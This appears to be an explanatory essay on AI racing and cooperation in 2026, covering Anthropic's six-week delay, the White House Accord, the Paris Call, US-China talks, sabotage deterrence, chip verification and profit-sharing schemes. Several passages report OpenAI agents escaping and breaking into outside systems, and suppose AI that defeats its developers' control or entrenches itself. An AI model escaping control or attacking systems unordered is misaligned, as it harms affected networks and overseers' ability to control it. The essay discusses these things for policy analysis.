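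Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, which makes it better evidence of restraint than any of the September endorsements. Investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, though one morning's price is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

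Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. The waits would then add up as follows:

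| Wait after each model | Total over six generations |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 540 days |

The longer waits would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The 14-day waits would total less than three months. The real delays would be shorter in every row because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Häggström would prefer to stop completely. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, and he describes Anthropic's measures as experiments that the company may change.

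There was little sign that rivals were following. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited its Gemini model's latest advance to self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to slow. He praised OpenAI, however, for publishing a new way to measure capabilities, which could help define a limit. A few days is too short to judge how competitors will respond. If they use Anthropic's six-week delay to overtake it, Anthropic will have less reason to extend the delay.

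### The White House Accord

The Trump administration preferred voluntary promises about safety to any limit on speed. On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

The companies promised four layers of protection: safety controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary but "morally binding" and leaves room for later federal legislation. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

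The audits are the part most likely to change what companies do, but their value depends on the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this the accord's giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited assessments of this kind and would gain from stricter rules on who can provide them. The concern is still reasonable, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

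The accord became more specific on 3 December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have minimum standards to check against.

### The Paris Call

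Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The table compares the call with the White House Accord.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
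| Main duties | Controls, monitoring, audits and board oversight | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Who checks | Outside auditors, whom the companies hire | Outside testers, but with no common limits on risk to test against |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Penalties | None in the accord itself | None, since it is a declaration |
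| Notable absences | Microsoft, Amazon and all Chinese developers | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

The shared alerts could be the most useful part of the Paris Call. If OpenAI told its competitors how its agents had escaped, they could check their own systems for the same weakness without losing much ground in the race. A company might still hesitate to report an embarrassing failure that nobody else had noticed. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets each company decide when outsiders should test its models.

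Neither document limits how capable a model can be or how quickly a company can build the next one, so companies could keep every promise in both and still race. Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call, but they signed the accord and so will have auditors. An auditor who found that a company had broken a promise could embarrass it, and consumer law might apply to a company that lied to its customers about the results. A company that openly withdrew from either arrangement would probably face no legal penalty.

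## Can the United States and China compete and cooperate on AI at once?

The United States and China did both in 2026. They agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, while the United States kept restricting China's access to advanced chips. Their agreements do not limit how fast either country can develop AI, so American companies still have to worry that slowing down would let Chinese developers catch up.

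### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in May 2024 and then went more than two years without another official dialogue (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The two countries did make one agreement in that period, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported the agreement.

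President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

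Xi came to Washington that week. Trump wrote beforehand that AI would be a big topic but he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026)). Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Each government then published its own list of results. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The American wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses Trump's term "super intelligence".

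Neither list defines an incident. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said the negotiators had been short of time and had left the details for November. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists what they still had to settle: which risks count as major, which incidents a country must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report.

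Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but that they "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026)). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

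| Result | Where it comes from | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written statements from both governments | Who takes part and what they can decide |
| Incident channel | Written statements from both governments | What counts as an incident and what happens after an alert |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's account | What the guardrails are |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's account | Which decisions it covers |

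The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

In an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent described the military understanding in two ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Ship defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles might break the first rule but not the second. Without a text, each government can choose the version it prefers. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both sides had published it.

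### What an incident channel could do

An AI system could attack computers in another country without anyone ordering it to. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, and if one of those systems had belonged to a Chinese power company, China might have suspected the American government. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could mistake cyber incidents involving AI for deliberate escalation. The two governments might avoid this mistake by alerting each other quickly, with enough technical detail to be believed.

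A leader could use the nuclear hotline without revealing much, but a useful warning about an escaped model would describe what the model can do and which defences it got past. The American government would also have to hear about the problem from a company first, and the company might want to keep it secret.

In November, the channel was still mostly a plan. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's interview afterwards announced that the channel had opened. A public test, such as a joint exercise with an invented incident, would be better evidence that the channel works than another promise.

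MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think the dialogue should stay modest, with technical experts exchanging good practice on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and leaving out export controls and access to American models. Bessent had similar plans, telling an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Talks like these do not require either country to slow down, so they can succeed while the two compete as hard as ever.

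### Competing over chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions extend to overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, which is a tier below the company's best.

The United States had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked about the agreement on the day of the new chip restrictions, a Chinese spokeswoman said countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups (China News Service). China formed its own AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times.

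The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump said on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that he opposed strong AI regulations and would not allow them, so his "minimum guardrails" would presumably have to be very light.

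Leaving chips out has probably made the talks easier, since the two governments can share warnings without first settling their dispute over exports. But a limit on AI development would almost certainly have to cover chips, because they are the easiest part of AI to count. The two governments can therefore put off discussing chips only while they want nothing beyond dialogue.

### The case for keeping a lead

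In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case for an American lead in AI. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that AI systems might then improve themselves very quickly. He argued that whoever got there first could gain a decisive military advantage, so he wanted democracies to win. He also thought a large lead would make AI safer, because a country that was two years ahead, rather than two months, could spend six months on a safety problem and still be ahead.

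Aschenbrenner was sceptical of treaties meant to keep rivals evenly matched. Under a nuclear treaty, a country that cheats may need years to build enough extra missiles to matter. If AI can improve itself, a country that breaks an agreement could pull far ahead before anyone reacts. He preferred to build a lead first and then, from a position of strength, offer other countries a share of the benefits.

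Anthropic argued for keeping the American lead in a 2026 paper that set out two scenarios for 2028. Bessent argues for it on more immediate grounds, saying that leading American models are the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

How a country extends its lead matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that at today's pace the leader would build a dangerously powerful system in 24 months and its pursuer in 27.

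| What happens | Leader arrives | Pursuer arrives | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep today's pace | Month 24 | Month 27 | 3 months |
| Only the leader speeds up | Month 18 | Month 27 | 9 months |
| Both speed up | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months |
| Chip controls slow the pursuer | Month 24 | Month 33 | 9 months |
| The pursuer steals the leader's model | Month 24 | Soon after | Almost none |

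If only the leader speeds up, it gains six months that it could use for safety work. But if the pursuer speeds up by as much, the lead stays the same and both have six months less to prepare. Chip controls avoid this problem, which makes them the most defensible way to extend a lead. They still give the pursuer a stronger reason to steal the leader's model, and only good security can address that risk.

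A lead also helps with safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. A government that feared losing even one month of its lead would be no safer with a nine-month lead. Anthropic gave up six weeks of its lead in November, which shows that a developer can do this, but no government has said how much of a lead it would give up.

### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence, that it would let one country dominate the others, is also a reason not to race. If it would, rivals would have good reason to attack a country before it finished building such a system. A system able to defeat another great power's armed forces might also be able to defeat its developers' attempts to control it. If the developers did keep control, the few people in charge could use it against the democracy they were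 supposed to protect.

Someone who favours racing could reply that AI might be powerful enough to matter but not to cause any of this. Better AI could improve a country's cyber defences and speed up its weapons research without making it invincible. That may well be true of the next few generations of models, but it supports ordinary competition more than a race, because a modest advantage would not justify a large extra risk of disaster.

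Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race would leave less time for safety research and could make nuclear war more likely. They also argue that cooperation would secure most of the benefits people hope to gain by winning. The legal site Lawfare has published the same argument.

How much a country must trust its rival before cooperating depends partly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a country, sharing success is worth 80, losing is worth 20 and a catastrophe is worth 0. A country that races has a 70% chance of beating its rival. Racing has a 20% risk of catastrophe, compared with 5% under an agreement.

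Racing is then worth 0.8 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20), or about 61. An agreement that both sides keep is worth 0.95 × 80, or 76. The country should still sign if the chance that its rival secretly breaks the agreement and wins is below about 27%. But if racing were no more dangerous than cooperating, that chance would have to be below about 7%.

Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore over how much extra danger racing causes and how likely a rival is to cheat successfully. Better inspections can lower the chance of successful cheating. Aschenbrenner and his critics also disagree about how bad losing would be. Anyone who thinks Chinese domination would be nearly as bad as extinction will give losing a much lower value than 20 and demand much stronger protection against cheating.

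### Is China's government trying to reach the same goal?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is determined to reach superintelligence before anyone else. The government's published plans fit this view, since they emphasise using AI throughout the economy. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government could meet both targets with models no better than today's. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious and could race even if their government did not. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the company was aiming for superintelligence.

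Chip purchases are better evidence of China's priorities than speeches, because they cost money. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, even though it could buy them under licence, because it wanted to build up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. A government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would want the best chips available, so this suggests that China cares more about long-term independence. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Chinese companies may have been renting enough good chips abroad, and their government may have feared that the United States would cut off supplies at a worse moment.

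Xi's appeals for human control of AI are much weaker evidence. He may mean them, but the president of a country that is behind would have reason to make such appeals anyway, because that country would benefit if the one ahead slowed down.

American officials could be repeating the mistake of the early 1940s, when scientists raced to beat a German bomb programme that Germany had already made a lower priority. But China's position could change quickly. It has skilled researchers, large companies and plenty of electricity, and its leaders might start a crash programme if the United States announced one. The American government should therefore avoid acting as if China already had such a programme, while watching for signs of one, such as the state pooling several companies' chips or moving leading researchers into secret work.

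### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang suggested a third possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that no great power would let a rival acquire AI strong enough to dominate it. The threatened state would sabotage the project, perhaps at first by secretly corrupting a training run, then by openly launching cyberattacks on power supplies, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. If every state expected this, none would try for dominance. They called the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

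The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require states to trust each other. AI data centres are big and easy to damage, and they depend on power stations, cooling and a lot of software. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already exists and that governments should make it more stable. They suggest telling rivals in advance which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres away from cities, and using inspections to show that a project isn't a bid for dominance.

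MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, on evidence that may be ambiguous, whereas a nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see. AI becomes more capable gradually, and training a dominant system may look much like training an ordinary one. If analysts reviewed a rival's progress every month, with a 2% chance each time of mistaking normal work for a bid for dominance, they would have a 38% chance of making at least one such mistake in two years.

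Waiting for clearer evidence is also dangerous, because if AI can improve itself quickly, a state might not recognise the threat until it is too late to stop it.

Sabotage might also fail. A state can rebuild a data centre and store copies of a trained model in several places, so an attack might delay its work by only a few months. Fear of attack would encourage both sides to spread their chips among hidden or underground sites, which would make inspections harder. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could also start a nuclear war, so a leader might not believe a rival's threat to do it.

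Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that carefully designed deterrence might have a place alongside cooperation. It could help most as the penalty for breaking an agreement. Exceeding a limit both countries had accepted, such as a maximum number of chips in one project, would be a much clearer trigger than a judgement about a rival's ambitions. Before resorting to sabotage, a country could respond more mildly, for example by cutting off the other's chip supply or ending a pause. But both countries would need a way to tell whether the other had crossed the limit.

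### Counting chips and watching data centres

Checking compliance with a limit on AI begins with chips because they are physical, expensive and hard to make. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was in the data centre its owner had declared. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) describes other sources of information, including satellite images, electricity use, customs and financial records, and whistleblowers.

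Large data centres are difficult to hide. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, which is roughly what 115,000 American homes use on average. Satellite images can show the buildings, the power lines and sometimes the heat, but not what the chips are doing.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model.

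1. Each chip occasionally saves a small, tamper-resistant record of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a log of how it trained each large model.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and collect their records.
4. The developer shows which training run each record came from, and inspectors repeat short stretches of that run to confirm that the log is true.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden project used 1% of a country's declared chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the project's chips. Inspectors could also run their checks on secure computers at the developer's site and report only whether the developer had kept to the limit. This would ease the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

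The method is harder to apply now than in 2023. Developers train many models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and rewarding the successes. Most of this computing resembles ordinary use by customers, so to tell the two apart, inspectors would need to know what happens to the results. Evaluators embedded in the company, like those at Anthropic, might find this out more easily than inspectors who visit occasionally.

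### Better algorithms

A limit on chips weakens as researchers find ways to do more with fewer of them. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If the eight-month rate continued, a project that now needs 100,000 chips would need about 12,500 in two years.

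| Years from now | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 2 | 12,500 | 18 megawatts |
| 4 | About 1,600 | About 2 megawatts |

After four years, the project would fit in an ordinary commercial building. An agreement would therefore have to lower its limits repeatedly or slow the research as well.

A draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent and restrict research into more efficient training. Restricting research would be far more intrusive than monitoring chips, because a researcher can have an idea at home and share it in conversation. A pause of a year or two would not need such strict rules, because algorithms would have less time to improve.

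### Secret sites

A country could also cheat with chips that inspectors do not know about. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Inspectors therefore could not start with a complete count.

A small secret site would take a long time to produce anything dangerous. If 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden project in three months, 10,000 would need about 30 months, assuming they worked just as efficiently. If spies, whistleblowers and electricity records together gave a 5% chance of exposing the smaller site each month, there would be a 79% chance of finding it before it finished.

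Better algorithms would weaken this protection too. Two years later, the same 10,000 chips could finish the project in under four months, and the chance of finding them in time would fall to about 18%. So an agreement might be fairly safe at first but become less safe each year, unless the two countries used the time to develop better ways to check compliance.

An early agreement would also be easier to check because fewer chips would be in circulation. China's own chip industry makes acting early more important. Inspectors can count chips made in Taiwan with the help of a few companies outside China, but they could count chips made in China only if Beijing let them into the factories. American export controls slow China down today, but they also encourage it to build the factories that outsiders would find hardest to monitor.

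## What would be lost if competition or cooperation won outright?

Unrestrained competition between AI developers might keep making AI cheaper and better, but it would leave people with little protection against a reckless developer. If developers cooperated so completely that one body controlled them all, people would have little protection against that body. Several proposals are meant to avoid both dangers by having developers compete over some things and cooperate on others.

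### What competition provides

AI has become cheaper quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75% fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year for one set of competition mathematics problems and about 25-fold for another.

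Competition may not have caused most of this fall, because better chips and algorithms would also cut a monopoly's costs. But competition affects how much of the saving reaches customers. Suppose the cost of answering a question falls from 10 cents to 1 cent. A monopoly might lower its price from 20 cents to 15, while a company with close rivals might have to charge 2 cents.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* offers some evidence of this pressure. It reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip are at most about a year behind the frontier. A company would therefore struggle to charge much for year-old capabilities. Epoch AI infers that companies have to keep improving their models or offer better services around them, so the pressure that keeps prices down also drives the race.

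Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have arrived later without the two companies' rivalry. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the same rivalry for a race towards ever more powerful models.

Rivals can also try methods that others have rejected. The Human Genome Project mapped large pieces of DNA and then sequenced them one by one, while Celera broke up the whole genome at once and reassembled it by computer. Many scientists doubted that Celera's method would work on such a large genome, but later projects widely adopted it. A single organisation can try several methods too. The Manhattan Project worked on two designs for a plutonium bomb, so it could switch in 1944 when the simpler one proved unworkable. But its leaders had to agree to fund the alternative, whereas Celera could go ahead without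 the Human Genome Project's approval.

Finally, competition limits how much power any one company has over others. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted military access to its AI. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude, according to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, and some ChatGPT users moved to Claude in protest. Those users could leave because they had an alternative, but the government also had an alternative to Anthropic, so competition makes it harder for a company to impose good terms as well as bad ones.

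### What unrestrained competition costs

If competition had no limits, each developer would be under pressure to take the same risks as its rivals, and only those that sacrificed the most for an advantage might survive. Even an arms race that never leads to war uses up money and talent that people could have spent on something better.

Unrestrained competition might not last. A company or state with a big enough lead could use its AI to stop anyone else from catching up, and the benefits of having rivals would disappear. People who value competition therefore have a reason to want some limits on it, just as antitrust law stops a successful company from buying all its competitors.

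Rivals might also attack a leader before it could win. In Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of a book on cooperation, Mark Miller, Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson point out that this danger would exist as long as states believed AI could become powerful enough to take over the world, even if it never could.

### One decision-maker at the top

The most complete form of cooperation would be Bostrom's singleton, the single top-level power that could stop competition from destroying what people value. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, writes that it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation.

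A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could enforce only a few basic rules and leave people free to pursue very different goals. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no government, in which everyone follows a moral code that requires them to favour others who follow it. Once enough people had adopted the code, it would be in the interest of the rest to join.

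Any singleton could solve global coordination problems. It could end arms races, stop competitors from using up the resources of space in a rush to claim them, and keep one group from seizing a decisive technology for itself. Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will probably form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international organisations.

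An international body that only licensed large AI projects would not be a singleton, since states would keep their armies and could overrule it. But if AI became powerful enough to defeat any army, whoever controlled the most capable systems might become a singleton without anyone planning it.

### The dangers of joint control

Companies that jointly controlled frontier AI could raise prices or hold back better products, and customers would have no alternative. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for allegedly agreeing to slow AI, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

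Joint control could also delay cures and economic growth. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. That equals the expected number of deaths from a 0.07% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, so the delay would save lives overall if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. A 50-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 3.7 percentage points.

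This calculation overstates the harm of delay by leaving out future generations, and understates it by leaving out the suffering that poverty and illness cause people alive today. Still, a short pause is much easier to justify than permanent control by an authority with no reason to hurry. A joint authority might save time by ending duplicated work, but it would have no rival to pressure it into moving faster, as Celera may have pressured the public genome project.

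An authority could also make a mistake that affects every developer. Suppose each safety method has a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and five developers choose their methods independently.

| | One authority, one method | Five developers, five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Every system has a serious flaw | 10% | 0.001% |
| At least one system has a serious flaw | 10% | 41% |

Having five developers is much safer than having one authority if people can abandon a flawed system for a sound one, but one authority is safer if a single flawed system could cause a global disaster. Real developers copy one another's methods, so the advantage of variety is smaller than the table indicates.

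Power that nobody can remove may be the worst danger. When a state governs badly today, its people can leave, and more successful countries can overtake it or inspire reform. Bostrom points out that none of this would work against a bad singleton, because there would be no other countries outside it. With good enough surveillance and control over people's minds, it might last forever. A singleton could therefore do more lasting harm than a state, even if it were no more likely to govern badly.

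### Cooperation without a controller

Miller, Duettmann and Peterson think voluntary cooperation among many people and AI systems would be safer than one controller, however well-meaning. Civilisation already combines the knowledge of people who disagree about almost everything, without first settling which values are right. They want to bring AI systems into this arrangement, with each too small to overpower the rest. They compare it to the American constitution, which divides power among institutions that obstruct one another. The framers accepted slower government to reduce the risk of tyranny.

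They argue that a participant's ultimate goals matter much less as long as it has to offer others something in return for what it wants. An AI system that wanted more resources would have to trade for them. Humans could still benefit from trade with AI that was better at everything, because the AI would gain by specialising in what it did best and leaving other work to people.

That last argument is less reassuring than it seems, because two parties can gain from trade even if one earns very little from it, and human workers might earn too little to live on. The proposal also depends on strong defences, since a powerful AI system would have no need to trade if it could steal. Miller, Duettmann and Peterson accept this and make computer security and mutual surveillance central to their plan. They also warn that the arrangement could fail if one participant grew almost as large as the rest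 of the world combined.

They are closer to Bostrom than they first appear. If everyone enforced the same rules of voluntary cooperation, and the rules were detailed enough to coordinate the whole world, Bostrom could call the result a singleton. They disagree with Bostrom mainly about whether anyone should have the power to override everyone else. A central authority could act faster against a dangerous AI project, but nobody could reliably stop the authority.

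### Four ways to combine the two

Most practical proposals take a few decisions out of competition and leave the rest.

| Arrangement | What stops being competitive | What stays competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Safety methods, test results and warnings | Models, prices and customers |
| Stopping to assist a rival | Everything between the two developers once one is close to AGI | Everything until then |
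| Sharing exceptional profits | Part of the very largest profits | Research, products and ordinary profits |
| A joint international laboratory | Development of the most capable models | Less capable AI and products built on the laboratory's models |

### Sharing safety research

Developers already share some safety research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum for this purpose in 2023, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's public models. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

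A leading company has good reason to take part in voluntary sharing, because a rival's accident could harm it directly or lead to harsh regulation. It can also keep its most valuable commercial secrets. But companies can stop sharing at any time. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that a further deal between the two companies collapsed after they had begun work on contracts.

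Sharing safety research can also speed up the race, because some of it makes AI more useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on training AI with people's judgements of its behaviour. They wanted AI systems to do what people intended, and the method later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

### A promise to stop and assist

OpenAI made a much more demanding promise in its 2018 Charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

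A leader might make this promise to encourage others to make it too, and would receive help as long as it stayed ahead. If it fell behind, it would have to give up its chance of winning. It would do so willingly only if it cared more about safe AGI than about who built it, or expected a fair share of the benefits.

The trigger suits a race with a clear leader. If one developer expected to build AGI in 21 months and its closest rival expected to in 24, both could have a better-than-even chance within two years, and each might expect the other to stop. They could also disagree about whose values were good enough. If the winner received its rival's chips and researchers, developers would have even more reason to be visibly ahead when the trigger was met.

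OpenAI's commitment to the promise is now unclear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement by the company's chief executive, leaves the promise out, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further", but he does not say that OpenAI would stop competing. By December it had not stopped competing with any other developer, although Anthropic had the leading public model in Raschka's comparison.

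### Sharing exceptional profits

*The Windfall Clause* (2019), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate much of any profits so large that a company could earn them only through a breakthrough that transformed the economy. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, with special attention to people the new AI had harmed.

A leader might agree because it would owe nothing unless it became extraordinarily rich, and the promise could win it public trust beforehand. But investors might prefer a rival that hadn't made the promise. A company might also try to pay out its profits as dividends before the clause applied. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis, identifies differences between English and American law that could make the clause hard to enforce in the United Kingdom.

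Frontier developers have made related promises instead of adopting the clause. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. The nonprofit now owns shares in the company and will receive more if the company reaches a valuation milestone. It will initially commit $25 billion, partly to curing diseases, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI has also offered the American government between 1% and 5% of its shares to start a fund for citizens.

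Anthropic announced its own plan in October 2026. If stockholders approve, it would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and its board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline (Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026)). If the rises compound, a tenfold increase in value would allow a total of 15%. But Anthropic would own the fund and has not yet decided who will benefit. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, said the announcement was more an intention for the future than "an act now" (Pollard and Grantham-Philips's *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026)).

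Sharing profits could make the result of a race fairer without slowing it much. In Tan's example, deploying AGI first brings 50 on average and costs 10. A developer that gave half of the 50 to charity would still gain 15 by deploying first, and it would have to give away 80% before the advantage disappeared. An American profit-sharing fund would also do little to reassure China, and it would give American voters and politicians a financial reason to oppose a slowdown.

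### A joint international laboratory

Governments could build the most capable AI together in one laboratory and ban anyone else from building anything as powerful. Companies would compete to turn the laboratory's models into products. The leading country might agree if it expected to be overtaken soon, or if it preferred a guaranteed share of safe AI to a chance of winning a dangerous race. No group of governments had set up such a laboratory by December 2026.

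Rival countries do run joint laboratories for less sensitive research. China, Russia, the United States, the European Union and three other countries agreed in 2006 to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. They hoped to start it up in about 2016 but now plan to begin research in 2034. Members make many of the parts at home so that each can develop its own industry, which has added to the delays. ITER shows that rivals can stay in a joint project for decades, but its members don't fear that one of them will use the reactor to win a war.

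A joint AI laboratory would not remove the need for verification, because any member could run a secret project alongside it. Members' scientists would also learn how to build the most advanced systems, and a country could later withdraw and use that knowledge. The planners of 1946 wanted to spread nuclear plants among many countries to guard against a similar risk. Spreading the laboratory's chips similarly would stop one country from seizing them all, but it would give thieves more places to attack.

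Governments would also have to decide who controlled the laboratory. If every member had a veto, one country could block an urgent safety measure. If a majority decided, the United States and China would each worry that the other could gather enough votes to control the world's most powerful AI.
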